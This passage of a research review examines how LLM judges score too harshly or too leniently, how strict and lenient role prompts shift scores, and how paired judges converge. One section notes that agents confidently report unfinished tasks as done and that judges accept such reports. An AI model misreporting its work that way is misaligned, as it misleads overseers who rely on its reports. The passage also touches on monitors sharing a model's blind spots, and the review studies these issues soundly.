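| | Grammar | −1.04 | −0.95 |
| | Conventions | −1.05 | −1.03 |
| Essays in English as a foreign language | Content | +0.18 | +0.02 |
| | Organisation | −0.24 | −0.40 |
| | Language | −0.50 | −0.62 |

With the short prompt, the same model scored the same learners' essays about right for cohesion but a full point too low for grammar and for conventions such as punctuation. The bias in grammar and conventions was consistent enough that five essays with human scores were sufficient to show that the model was too harsh.

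Kucia and colleagues suggest that human raters forgive faulty language as long as the message is clear. They also note that their prompts omitted the writers' age and first language, so the models may have scored learners against the standard of an idealised native speaker. They tested neither explanation. An older comparison, *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?* (2024), is consistent with the first, since its human raters seemed to overlook spelling and grammar mistakes that the LLMs detected. ChatGPT was stricter than those raters, while Llama was closer to them. If the first explanation is right, the LLM judge assesses the essay accurately but deducts more for small mistakes than a teacher would.

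More detailed instructions had no consistent effect on severity. The full rubric made all five models less harsh for the single overall score. It made all five harsher on the essays in English as a foreign language and had mixed effects on the learners' essays. Kucia and colleagues suspect that long descriptions of several criteria at once interfere with one another and push the model towards strict scoring.

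LLM judges often score essays harshly, but not always. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), LLMs graded Estonian examination essays about as accurately and consistently as human raters, and their scores always fell within the range of human scores.

### Where judges score too high

Outside essay scoring, there is evidence that language-model judges score higher than humans rather than lower. Jung, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *How Model Size, Temperature, and Prompt Style Affect LLM-Human Assessment Score Alignment*, used transcripts of 21 German medical students who each interviewed four fictional patients. Two human raters with medical expertise scored the students' clinical reasoning on eight items from 1 to 5, as did GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, each at two temperatures and with two prompts. All eight combinations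 of model, temperature and prompt gave average scores above the human average of 3.19.

The excess depended mostly on the model. GPT-4o averaged between 3.3 and 3.4. Its version closest to the human raters averaged 3.29, and with so few students that gap could be due to chance. GPT-4o-mini went as high as 3.9. A higher temperature and a prompt to act as an expert each added about a quarter of a point to GPT-4o-mini's scores. Sunkavalli found almost no effect of temperature on severity, so the temperature effect may be specific to GPT-4o-mini. The four versions of GPT-4o-mini agreed well with one another but hardly at all with the human raters.

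According to *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making* (2026), earlier work in clinical settings also found that AI scorers gave higher scores than people. But the three LLMs that scored diagnoses of hospital patients were consistently stricter than the human experts.

#### Reviews of research papers

The largest gaps on a graded scale come from peer review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) compared human and LLM scores for submissions to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Human reviewers gave an average score of 4.3, compared with 6.8 for GPT and 7.9 for both Llama and Qwen. The LLMs' scores also varied much less, with standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.0, compared with 1.9 for the human reviewers.

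*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) shows how such a narrow range affects papers of different quality. Human reviewers gave an average of 3.4 to papers that clearly deserved rejection, 5.4 to borderline papers and 6.8 to papers that clearly deserved acceptance. Two LLMs that read the text without knowing who wrote it gave every group between 7.0 and 7.2. Their scores were therefore more than three and a half points too high for the worst papers and nearly right for the best. When they also saw the papers' figures, their scores rose for every group, by as much as 0.9 points for one model.

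*When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) found the same gradient. Papers with a human average of 2.5 or less received at least a 3 from the LLMs, and the excess shrank to 0.34 points for papers that people rated highly. Regression to the mean could explain part of this gradient, because the papers were grouped by the same human scores that the LLM scores were compared with. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) avoided this problem by using one human review to sort the papers and the rest for comparison. Reviews written entirely by LLMs still gave substantially higher scores than human reviews at every level of quality, and the LLM scores barely rose as the papers got better.

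Newer results are less one-sided. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) tested models from three providers on 300 submissions to ICLR 2026. The OpenAI and Anthropic models scored rejected papers and ordinary accepted papers much as human reviewers did, but gave lower scores to papers chosen for oral presentation, the most selective category. These models still used a narrower range of scores than human reviewers, but the error was now at the top of the scale instead of the bottom.

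#### Agents that report success

Developers also use LLM judges to decide whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer, such as editing a file or filling in a web form. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 judges on 1,019 recordings of such work. Three people had labelled each recording as a success or a failure, and senior reviewers settled disagreements. The judges wrongly accepted failures three times as often as they wrongly rejected successes. For the strongest judges, the ratio was about two to one. Failures made up 57% of the recordings, which gave judges somewhat more chances to accept wrongly, but far too few to explain the three-to-one ratio.

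Sun and colleagues trace the problem to the agent's written account of its work. When they removed the text describing each step, 22.7% of the verdicts changed, while changing the screenshots altered only 5% to 7%. A judge that relies on this text will tend to accept a report of success from an agent that stopped early. A few judges were strict instead. Claude Haiku 4.5, the harshest judge of English essays in Sunkavalli's audit, rejected 19% of the successful recordings and accepted 13% of the failed ones.

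Judging whether an agent finished its task is less subjective than judging the quality of an essay. But Sun and colleagues also asked the judges to rate something more subjective, how well the agent's actions in the successful recordings matched what the user wanted. The judges gave the top rating almost regardless of what the agent had done.

#### A rubric that permits mainly one kind of error

Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues (2026) found a smaller leniency in *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge*. Native speakers of Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic graded 302 answers to questions about their dialects and cultures, and five LLMs graded the same answers. Four of the LLMs were too generous, by 2.0% to 6.6%, and GPT-5.4 was too strict by 1.1%.

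The design explains some of this. The human expert listed the errors in each answer with a penalty for each, and the judge had to say whether each listed error was present. A judge could score too high by missing a listed error, but it could not lower the score by finding another one. It could err in both directions only on the list of things a good answer should contain. Abdoli and colleagues note that when a rubric consists mostly of penalties, leniency and inaccuracy amount to the same failure. Each answer also had only one human grader, and the Egyptian and Iraqi experts differed in how lenient they were.

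### Effects of scale, prompt detail and model

These studies used different models, prompts and scales, any of which could help explain why their results differ. In October 2026, Vaugrante and Hagendorff varied all three in one experiment. Ten models, among them Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Kimi K3, rated sentences for positive or negative feeling and for toxicity. The researchers tested each model with three prompts of increasing detail and four scales: 1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100. They converted all the scores to the 1-to-7 scale and compared them with the average ratings of 10 people for feeling and 15 for toxicity.

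Most of the judges gave scores close to the human level. The average absolute bias was 0.07 points for feeling and 0.16 for toxicity, or 1% and 3% of the scale, whereas the judges in Sunkavalli's audit scored English essays 12% to 31% too low. Rating the tone of a sentence or two seems to leave much less room for bias than grading an essay.

On the toxicity task, a harsh judge scores sentences higher than people do, because a higher score means a more toxic sentence. When judges rate feeling, neither end of the scale is stricter.

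The scale had its largest effect on toxicity. Judges that used the scale from −3 to 3 rated the sentences 0.31 points too toxic on average, and changing only the scale moved one judge's bias by 0.93 points. The likely reason is that 0 is the midpoint of that scale. A judge may give a harmless sentence a 0 to mean that it contains no toxicity, but this converts to a 4 on the scale from 1 to 7, where a human rater would have given the sentence a 1.

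Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, gave the same explanation after testing five models and sixteen scales. On scales with negative numbers, the models put many more texts in the most toxic category. More generally, changing one feature of the scale moved scores by about a tenth of the scale's length and put about 20% of texts in a different category (low, middle or high). For toxicity, 29% to 40% of texts changed category. Jo and colleagues mainly compared each model with itself, so most of these figures measure instability rather than harshness or leniency.

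More detailed prompts helped in one study but not in the other. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's experiment, a long prompt with a description of every score and several scored examples reduced the average toxicity bias from 0.21 to 0.12, but made no difference for feeling. Much of the reduction came from the scale from −3 to 3, without which the average fell only from 0.14 to 0.11. Jo and colleagues found that a rubric barely made scores more stable across scales. This may be because their rubric broke toxicity down into several aspects but included no scored examples to show the models how to use the numbers.

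The direction of the bias depended most on the choice of model. Each model tended to rate either too high or too low, usually in the same direction on both tasks. Replacing one model with another, with the same prompt and scale, shifted the bias by up to 0.39 points for feeling and 0.53 for toxicity.

### When "leniency" means a share of errors

In a separate experiment, Vaugrante and Hagendorff gave the ten models 600 difficult questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Each question came with the correct answer and an answer written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the models judged whether Gemini's answer was right. Leniency is defined differently here, as the proportion of a judge's mistakes that were wrong answers accepted as right. It was 81.3% with the shortest prompt and 52.4% with the longest.

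These percentages are easy to misread, because the judges were right about 96.5% of the time. With the short prompt, they made 406 mistakes in 12,000 verdicts, about 330 of them false acceptances and 76 false rejections. The long prompt made them stricter and slightly less accurate. They made 475 mistakes with it, as false acceptances fell by a quarter to about 249 and false rejections tripled to about 226.

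With the long prompt, nine of the ten models became stricter by this measure, all except Claude Sonnet 5. The prompt's instructions may have caused this rather than its length, since it told the judges to check the reasoning behind each answer and to reject the whole answer if it contained one critical error. How much internal reasoning a model did before answering made no difference.

The models again differed widely. Over all prompts, false acceptances made up 41% of GPT-5.6 Terra's mistakes and 97% of Gemini 3.7 Flash's. The second figure may reflect a preference for answers from a related model, since both Gemini models come from Google. The correct verdicts also depended partly on the judges themselves. Vaugrante and Hagendorff took the majority's verdict as correct wherever at least 90% of the combinations of model and settings agreed, and resolved only the other 47 items by hand. An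 error shared by nearly all the judges would therefore have counted as a right answer.

The measure cannot be compared with a bias in points. A judge that makes two mistakes in 600 verdicts, both false acceptances, has a leniency of 100%, although it is almost always right. The measure also depends on the material, because a set of mostly wrong answers gives a judge more chances to accept one by mistake. Each question has a correct answer, so the drop from 81.3% to 52.4% does not show that a longer prompt would make a judge harsher on essays. Kucia and colleagues tested that directly, and the result varied with the criteria and the collection.

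### Which conditions go with which direction

Low scores are most common for student writing, especially for grammar and conventions. High scores are most common for weak research papers and for failed tasks that an agent describes as finished. This may be because some faults are easier to see than others. A misspelt word is easy to see, and an LLM will count it even where a teacher would let it pass. But a judge has to check the work to find a badly designed experiment in a fluent paper, or an unfinished task that an agent confidently reports as done. Visibility doesn't explain why three LLMs were stricter than medical experts about diagnoses, or why a judge's severity changes when it gives one overall score instead of five.

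Compression explains some of the remaining pattern, since a judge that gives almost everything a 7 is lenient where people average 4.3 and severe where they average 8. But it doesn't explain why a judge's scores cluster at a particular level. The reviewing models' scores clustered at 7 or 8, rather than at 5 or 6, the middle of the scale.

The human standards differ too. Conference reviewers have to reject most of what they read, while teachers who mark learners' essays may want to encourage them. An LLM judge that applied one standard to everything would look lenient beside the reviewers and harsh beside the teachers. To test this, a study would need the same judges to use the same kind of prompt and scale on several types of work that trained people had also scored. None of these studies did that. *Agents-as-Peers* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, 2026) had twelve LLMs score one another's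 answers to 420 questions on many subjects, and found that they differed markedly in severity. But those answers had no human scores, so the results can't show which of the twelve were too harsh.

It is just as unclear why models differ in severity. Sunkavalli found that successive versions of the same model could differ by more than 100 points out of 1,000, in either direction, so severity is not stable across one company's models. Kucia and colleagues leave open whether the strictness about grammar comes from the texts the models were first trained on or from the later training that shapes how they respond.

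## How a strict, lenient or expert role changes one judge's scores

A model's severity depends partly on its instructions, so a developer can change it by giving the judge a role. Song and colleagues (August 2026) measured how much this changes the scores. They mainly studied what happens when a strict and a lenient judge confer, but they also had each model score alone with plain, strict and lenient prompts. These solo scores show the effect of a role without another judge's influence.

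### The texts and the judges

Song and colleagues randomly drew 600 essays from a corpus of the National Institute of Korean Language, 100 for each of six essay questions. The English texts are 700 summaries from SummEval, in which seven systems each summarised the same 100 news articles. Judges scored the summaries from 1 to 5 for coherence (how well organised the summary is), consistency (whether it sticks to the facts in the article), fluency, and relevance (whether it covers the main points).

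The six judges were OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 (4, 12 and 27 billion parameters) and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 (9 and 27 billion). The researchers ran all six at temperature zero and suppressed lengthy reasoning where possible. These models are small or mid-sized, so the results may not apply to much larger models or to models that reason at length before scoring.

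### Prompts that are not mirror images

Under the strict prompt for essays, the judge should score a criterion no higher than 3 without specific evidence of quality, and consider a 1 or 2 for a major flaw. Under the lenient prompt, the judge should give at least a 3 unless it finds an obvious flaw, and may give a 4 to work with some weaknesses.

These limits are symmetrical around 3, the middle of the scale, but the texts usually score higher. Human raters averaged 3.486 on the essays and 4.285 on the summaries. A lenient judge can therefore keep to its floor of 3 and still score most of the work lower than people did, whereas a strict judge that finds no specific evidence has to score below the human average. The floor raises only scores that would otherwise have been 1 or 2, while the cap lowers scores that would have been 4 or 5. The plain judges averaged 3.345 on the essays, so they probably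 gave more 4s and 5s than 1s and 2s, which would leave the floor fewer scores to change.

The lenient essay prompt forbids the judge to invent strengths, but the strict essay prompt doesn't forbid it to invent flaws.

For summaries, the strict prompt caps relevance and consistency at 2 for generic descriptions without evidence from the article, and sets consistency at 1 if the summary contains an invented fact. The lenient prompt instructs the judge to give the summary the benefit of the doubt, allow higher scores when its general direction matches the article, and penalise only content that appears nowhere in the article.

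Even the plain prompts lean slightly towards strictness. Both include a warning against giving high scores on a general impression, but no such warning about low scores. The plain summary prompt also describes the judge as "strict and consistent". Song and colleagues wrote a balanced prompt, with instructions to consider both strengths and weaknesses and avoid bias in either direction, but they used it only for pairs of judges that confer.

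Each role prompt combines a general stance with numerical rules, so the experiment can't show whether the word "strict" or the cap on unsupported scores lowers the average more.

### What the roles did to the scores

The table gives averages over the six models. Song and colleagues report the lenient condition as a shift from the human average, so its average in the table is the human average plus that shift.

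| | Average score | Difference from people | Difference from plain judge | RMSE | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays: people | 3.486 | | | | |
| Essays: plain judge | 3.345 | −0.14 | | 0.644 | 0.504 |
| Essays: strict judge | 2.733 | −0.75 | −0.61 | 0.973 | 0.499 |
| Essays: lenient judge | 3.572 | +0.09 | +0.23 | 0.582 | 0.478 |
| Summaries: people | 4.285 | | | | |
| Summaries: plain judge | 3.935 | −0.35 | | 0.682 | 0.458 |
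| Summaries: strict judge | 3.672 | −0.61 | −0.26 | 0.884 | 0.447 |
| Summaries: lenient judge | 4.228 | −0.06 | +0.29 | 0.498 | 0.417 |

The strict role lowered the scores but did not much change the order of the texts. Song and colleagues tested this with a bootstrap, which repeats a comparison on many random resamples of the data. On both tasks, the scores fell far more than chance would produce, while chance could easily explain the small drops in correlation (p = 0.54 for essays and 0.21 for summaries). The test treats the six models as fixed, so its results apply to these models, not to language models in general.

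The models reacted very differently. In the next table, each cell gives the result with the plain prompt and then with the strict one.

| Judge | RMSE, essays | Correlation, essays | RMSE, summaries | Correlation, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.52 → 1.20 | 0.52 → 0.48 | 1.09 → 1.59 | 0.48 → 0.45 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.60 → 0.62 | 0.41 → 0.46 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.27 → 0.28 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.64 → 0.91 | 0.55 → 0.51 | 0.58 → 0.55 | 0.42 → 0.38 |
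| Gemma 3 27B | 0.53 → 0.58 | 0.53 → 0.52 | 0.41 → 0.61 | 0.54 → 0.51 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.64 → 1.06 | 0.48 → 0.49 | 0.75 → 0.94 | 0.45 → 0.50 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.94 → 1.47 | 0.53 → 0.54 | 0.80 → 1.15 | 0.59 → 0.57 |

The strict role raised the RMSE in eleven of the twelve cases, but it raised the correlation in five and lowered it in seven. With the strict prompt, Qwen3.5 27B had the largest error of the six models on essays and also the best correlation. GPT-4o-mini had the smallest essay error with the plain prompt and the second largest with the strict one, so testing only the plain prompt would have been a poor guide to its behavior in a role.

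Gemma 3 4B's role changed its scores, though the effect is easy to miss because its strict and lenient versions both scored close to the human average. In the opening round of the debates, before either judge had seen the other's scores, the two versions differed by about 0.6 points on the essays. The midpoint between them was 3.50, almost exactly the human average. For Qwen3.5 27B the midpoint was 2.76. How far a strict role leaves a judge from the human average therefore depends on where the judge's scores start as well as on how far the role moves them.

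### The choice of zero point

Song and colleagues conclude that the lenient role has only about a tenth of the effect of the strict one. This would be a large role asymmetry, meaning that one of two opposed roles moves the scores much more than the other. They base this on distances from the human average, which were 0.086 points for the lenient role and 0.754 for the strict role on essays, and 0.057 and 0.613 on summaries.

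A judge's distance from the human average combines the effect of the role with the bias the judge already had. With the plain prompt, the judges scored summaries 0.35 points below the human average, so a role prompt that changed nothing would appear as a shift of −0.35. The lenient prompt raised the judges' average by 0.29 points and removed most of the bias, but the average was still 0.057 points below the human one. Treating that −0.057 as the effect of the role would wrongly suggest that the lenient prompt made the judges slightly harsher.

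The effect of a role is better measured by comparing a judge's scores with the role to the same judge's scores without it. On essays, the strict role lowers scores by 0.61 and the lenient role raises them by 0.23, more than a third as much. On summaries, the two effects are about the same size: the strict role lowers scores by 0.26 and the lenient role raises them by 0.29. These differences also don't depend on how the researchers rescaled the essay marks.

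But the plain judge is also an imperfect baseline, especially on summaries, because its prompt already asks for strictness. With a neutral prompt, its average score might have been higher, so the strict role would have changed scores more and the lenient role less. Song and colleagues mention the wording and argue that it works against their main claim, because it puts the plain judge at a disadvantage in the comparison with debate. They didn't measure its effect.

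The limited room at the top of the scale has the opposite effect. The plain average on summaries was 3.935, so scores could rise by 1.07 points or fall by 2.94. The lenient role covered 28% of the distance to the top, while the strict role covered only 9% of the distance to the bottom. On essays, the lenient role covered 14% and the strict role 26%. By this measure, the lenient role was stronger than the strict role on summaries but weaker on essays.

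The evidence that a strict role has a stronger effect than a lenient one therefore comes from the essays. The prompts could explain the difference there, because a cap on unsupported scores can change more scores than a floor of 3 can. The distance between the strict and lenient averages, which is 0.84 points on essays and 0.56 on summaries, doesn't depend on the zero point. Neither does the midpoint between them, which Song and colleagues compare with the scores of judges that have conferred.

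### Why leniency reduced the error but weakened the ranking

The lenient judges came closest to the human scores by RMSE but were the worst of the three at ranking. One change can cause both results. Suppose people give four essays 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a plain judge gives them 1, 2, 3 and 5. The judge's order is perfect, and its RMSE is 0.87. If a lenient prompt raises every score below 3 to 3, the judge's scores become 3, 3, 3 and 5. Their average now matches the human average and the RMSE falls to 0.71, but the three weaker essays are tied, so the Spearman correlation drops from 1 to 0.77.

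Something similar probably happened in the experiment. The lenient role removed nearly all of the average bias on summaries, which explains part of the improvement but not all of it. If every plain judge had been too low by the same 0.35 points, removing this bias would have reduced the RMSE on summaries from 0.682 to about 0.585, but the lenient judges reached 0.498. On essays, the same calculation gives 0.63, and the actual figure was 0.582. The rest of the improvement could come from a narrower spread of scores or from models whose bias was much larger than the average. Song and colleagues publish neither the spread of the lenient scores nor the lenient results for each model, so both explanations remain open.

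The drops in correlation under the lenient role (0.026 on essays and 0.041 on summaries) were not tested for statistical significance. But they are about four to five times as large as the drops under the strict role and, given the precision of the strict comparison, are unlikely to be due to chance.

The paper's headline finding is that the plain judge agrees best with people on both measures. This comes from a comparison with the strict judge and three forms of debate; the lenient judge's results are in an appendix. When those are included, the plain judge still has the best rank correlation, but the lenient judge has a lower RMSE. Song and colleagues acknowledge this and suspect that the lower RMSE is an artefact of collections with high human scores. It doesn't affect the finding that the plain judge outperforms the debates on average, because the lenient judge also worked alone.

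A low RMSE for one role on one collection is weak evidence of which role is best elsewhere. The lenient role helped where the plain judges were too harsh. On research papers, which LLM judges tend to score too high, it would probably increase the error, and a strict role might reduce it.

### Roles when there is a right answer

Roles can also affect judges on tasks with checkable answers. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave small judges a question, the correct answer and a model's solution, and asked whether the solution was right. The questions covered mathematics, science and general reasoning. Five of the judges repeated the test in six roles, including a strict one and a lenient one that offered partial credit and forgave errors. Each result is based on 64,824 verdicts. The table shows the change in a judge's accuracy, in percentage points, compared with having no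 role.

| Judge | Strict, quick verdict | Lenient, quick verdict | Strict, with reasoning | Lenient, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.1 | −10.2 | −5.4 | −2.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | +1.5 | +2.2 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | +0.3 | −0.2 | +0.1 | −1.3 |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | −1.4 | −1.3 | −11.9 | −1.1 |

The accuracy of the two largest models hardly changed, while two smaller ones each lost more than ten points in one condition. Laddha and colleagues suggest that Llama, in the lenient role, accepted wrong answers because the attempt seemed reasonable, and that Phi-4-mini, in the strict role, reasoned its way into rejecting right ones. Allowing Phi-4-mini to reason made it far more sensitive to its role, but the accuracy of Llama and Qwen3 4B varied less across the six roles with reasoning than without.

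A role can make a judge stricter without changing its accuracy, because the judge may reject more wrong answers but also more right ones. This nearly happened with the long prompt that Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested. Stable accuracy is therefore not enough to show that strong judges resist roles when an answer can be checked. Laddha and colleagues measured accuracy in each role but not the direction of the errors, so a change in severity could be hidden in their results.

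The comparison with Song and colleagues' experiment is also rough. A judge given the correct answer can score against it whatever its role, but when a judge scores an essay, the role may determine what a 3 means. The two experiments also used different models and prompts, and any of these differences could explain why the strongest judges in one of them gave much steadier scores.

### Strictness with and without a detailed rubric

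*AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making* separates the judge's role from its information about the task. Four open-weight models scored AI-written drug recommendations for 16 invented patients with type 2 diabetes. They rated seven aspects, such as dosage, side effects and cost, from 0 to 100.

The judges worked under two protocols. In the first, called GR for "Gold Rubric", each judge received a list of the decisions that a good recommendation for that patient had to contain. The researchers based the list on American treatment guidelines, and three senior diabetes specialists validated it. The judge gave each item 0 (absent or contradicted), 1 (partly addressed) or 2 (fully addressed), and the total determined the score. In the second protocol, the judge had no list and used its own medical knowledge to choose a score from 0 to 100.

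The lenient, moderate and strict prompts differed only in what earned a full score. The strict version required an explicit link to the patient, an appropriate action and a concrete next step. The moderate version required one explicit link and one concrete action. The lenient version accepted safe and appropriate advice even if the link to the patient was only implied. The criteria for a zero were the same in all three. This is a narrower change than in the essay experiment, where the strict judge presumed flaws.

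| Judge | Lenient minus strict, no rubric | Lenient minus strict, with rubric | Moderate to lenient, with rubric | Moderate to strict, with rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5 | 3.49 | 8.15 | +2.63 | −5.53 |
| GLM-5 | 2.31 | 5.64 | +3.35 | −2.30 |
| Gemma-4 | 1.49 | 4.20 | +1.35 | −2.85 |
| Nemotron | 1.29 | 7.92 | +5.93 | −2.00 |

The gap between the lenient and strict versions widened for every judge given the rubric. According to the researchers, an instruction to be strict has little effect unless the judge has something specific to be strict about. With a list of required decisions, the judge can apply the higher standard to each one.

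The scoring method may account for part of the widening. When a strict judge lowers an item from 2 to 1, that item loses half its value. Qwen-3.5's gap of 8.15 points would arise if this happened to about one item in six. A judge that picks a single number can express the same doubt by taking off a point or two. Scores also varied more under GR in general, with the middle half covering a range 1.7 to 3.7 times as wide. The lenient–strict gap grew by a factor of 2.3 to 2.8 for three of the judges, about what the wider spread would predict, and by a factor of 6 for Nemotron. The researchers note that the two protocols differ in both scoring format and rubric, so the design can't separate these causes.

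The study measures both roles against a moderate prompt. Under GR, two judges moved further towards strictness than towards leniency, and two did the reverse. Across the four judges, the average movements were about 3.3 points up and 3.2 down. This balance depends on where the moderate wording lies between the extremes, but there is no evidence here that strict instructions are inherently stronger than lenient ones.

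The roles also changed scores less than the choice of model or the use of the rubric did. Without the rubric, replacing Qwen-3.5 with Gemma-4 raised the average score by 13 points, several times the effect of any role. Adding the rubric lowered average scores by 8 to 50 points, depending on the aspect. The study has no human scores for these recommendations, so it can't show which version of a judge scored most like a doctor.

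### Expert personas and trained characters

An expert role gives the judge an identity but no instruction about how strict to be. It raised GPT-4o-mini's already generous scores of the German students' interviews by about a quarter of a point and worsened agreement with the human raters, although Jung and colleagues had expected it to bring LLM scores closer to the human ones. The estimated increase for GPT-4o was about half as large, but with only 21 students the difference between the two models could be due to chance.

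The human experts were stricter than any of the LLM judges, so a model that imitated them well should have lowered its scores. Jung and colleagues didn't establish why the scores rose instead. The word "expert" doesn't specify how these raters distinguished a 3 from a 4. Jung and colleagues propose adding scored examples to the prompt, which would show the model the distinction.

Training can also give a model a lasting character, which affects its scores even when the scoring prompt assigns no role. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026), models trained to have different characters scored the same stories, and the judge's character shifted the scores. Trained character may therefore be one reason models differ in severity when they receive the same prompt, though a study of stories can't show how much of the difference between essay judges it explains.

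Garg's concern was scalable oversight, the use of models to supervise systems that may be more capable than the supervisor. The best monitor for a model may be built on the same base model, and might therefore share that model's values and blind spots. In the experiment, judges only slightly favoured stories by authors that shared their character or model family, and sharing a family didn't help a judge recognise an author's character. The shift therefore looks more like a difference in standards or taste than like favouritism. A developer can rewrite a strict prompt that makes scores too low, but a shift that comes from training remains when the prompt is neutral.

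## What happens when a strict and a lenient judge confer

A developer who finds a strict judge too harsh might pair it with a lenient one and let the two discuss each text. If both moved equally, their joint score would be halfway between the scores they give alone. In the experiment by Song and colleagues, the midpoint was about 3.15 on the essays and 3.95 on the summaries. The joint scores were lower, at 2.90 and 3.83, and matched the human scores less closely than the scores of a single judge with a plain prompt did.

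### The procedure step by step

The strict and lenient judges first score the text separately. They then spend four rounds reading each other's assessments and revising their own scores, with notes on each criterion. The consensus score is the average of their final scores. The procedure takes ten calls to the model for each text, compared with one for a solo judge.

The consensus score can end up closer to one judge's first score than to the other's. Suppose the strict judge gives the pupil's essay on banning phones a 2 for organisation because it has no conclusion, and the lenient judge gives it a 4 because the argument is easy to follow. The lenient judge reads the criticism about the conclusion, confirms that it is missing, and drops to 3. The strict judge finds the lenient judge's reason too vague to count as evidence and stays at 2. If neither moves again, the consensus score is 2.5,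 half a point below the average of their first scores.

Song and colleagues also ran two altered versions of the debate. In one, both judges are neutral, work from the same balanced prompt, and exchange assessments over the same number of rounds. In the other, the judges keep their strict and lenient roles but can't see each other's numbers. The researchers removed the other judge's scores, replaced every numeral in its comments with a placeholder, and stated in the prompt that the numbers were hidden.

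### Average results

The table compares these three kinds of pair with the plain solo judge. All figures are averages over the six models.

| | RMSE | Spearman correlation | Mean score | Difference from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays: people | | | 3.486 | |
| Essays: plain solo judge | 0.644 | 0.504 | 3.345 | −0.14 |
| Essays: strict–lenient pair | 0.935 | 0.424 | 2.900 | −0.59 |
| Essays: neutral pair | 0.733 | 0.451 | 3.249 | −0.24 |
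| Essays: strict–lenient pair, numbers hidden | 1.040 | 0.399 | 2.767 | −0.72 |
| Summaries: people | | | 4.285 | |
| Summaries: plain solo judge | 0.682 | 0.458 | 3.935 | −0.35 |
| Summaries: strict–lenient pair | 0.813 | 0.409 | 3.831 | −0.45 |
| Summaries: neutral pair | 0.687 | 0.447 | 3.964 | −0.32 |
| Summaries: strict–lenient pair, numbers hidden | 0.994 | 0.368 | 3.667 | −0.62 |

The plain judge did best on both tasks, by RMSE and by rank correlation. Its lead over the strict–lenient pair is very unlikely to be due to chance, and so is the further loss when the numbers were hidden (p < 0.0001 for each comparison on both tasks). The neutral pair did slightly worse than the plain judge on summaries, but that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.32). The gap was larger on essays, but Song and colleagues published no significance test for it.

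The strict–lenient pair had a slightly lower RMSE than a strict judge working alone, and the difference was statistically clear on both tasks. But the strict role alone hardly changed the ranking, whereas the pair's rank correlation on essays was only 0.424. Ranking errors are harder to correct than overly low scores, because adding a constant to the scores doesn't restore their order.

### How much the strict judge counted

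A simple calculation shows how unevenly the two judges gave way. Treat the consensus score as a weighted average of the scores that the strict and lenient judges give alone:

consensus = w × strict + (1 − w) × lenient

Solving for w, the weight on the strict judge, gives

w = (lenient − consensus) ÷ (lenient − strict)

On the essays, this is (3.572 − 2.900) ÷ (3.572 − 2.733), or 0.672 ÷ 0.839, which is about 80%.

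| | Essays | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Strict judge alone | 2.733 | 3.672 |
| Lenient judge alone | 3.572 | 4.228 |
| Midpoint | 3.153 | 3.950 |
| Consensus | 2.900 | 3.831 |
| Weight on the strict judge | 80% | 71% |
| Consensus, numbers hidden | 2.767 | 3.667 |
| Weight on the strict judge, numbers hidden | 96% | 101% |

Song and colleagues don't report these weights, which are calculated from their published averages. Their central finding is that the consensus fell well below the midpoint, which they describe as dominance of the strict stance. A more demanding definition of strict dominance requires the consensus to be closer to the strict judge's solo score than to the midpoint, which means a weight above 75%. The essays meet this definition and the summaries narrowly miss it. The miss is too small to matter much, because the two solo averages on summaries are only 0.56 points apart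 and a consensus 0.02 points lower would have reached 75%.

The weight of 101% shows that the formula describes the outcome and not the process, because an average of two numbers cannot lie outside their range. When the numbers were hidden, at least one of the judges must have ended below the strict judge's starting level.

The gap between the judges' final scores can be used to estimate how far each one moved. With the numbers visible, the final essay scores differed by 0.176 points on average. If the lenient judge still scored higher, it ended near 2.99 and the strict judge near 2.81, which means the lenient judge came down by almost 0.6 points and the strict judge went up by less than 0.1. For the summaries, the same method gives a drop of 0.36 points for the lenient judge and a rise of 0.12 for the strict judge.

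This estimate assumes that the judges' opening scores match their solo scores, which is reasonable because the models and prompts were the same. It also assumes that the lenient judge ended higher on every text, because the published distance doesn't show which judge was higher. If the strict judge ended higher on any of them, the true averages were closer together than estimated. If both averages had ended at exactly 2.90, the lenient judge's would have fallen by 0.67 points and the strict judge's would have risen by 0.17.

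### Drift from round to round

The average error generally rose after the first exchange and later rounds didn't correct it, but the models differed widely. On the essays, which people scored 3.49 on average, GPT-4o-mini's pair fell from 3.08 to 2.45, Qwen3.5 27B's from 2.76 to 2.32, and Gemma 3 12B's from 3.06 to 2.79. Gemma 3 27B's pair stayed between 3.50 and 3.57 throughout, and Gemma 3 4B's rose slightly, from 3.50 to 3.61. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.5 27B account for about 70% of the average fall below the midpoint.

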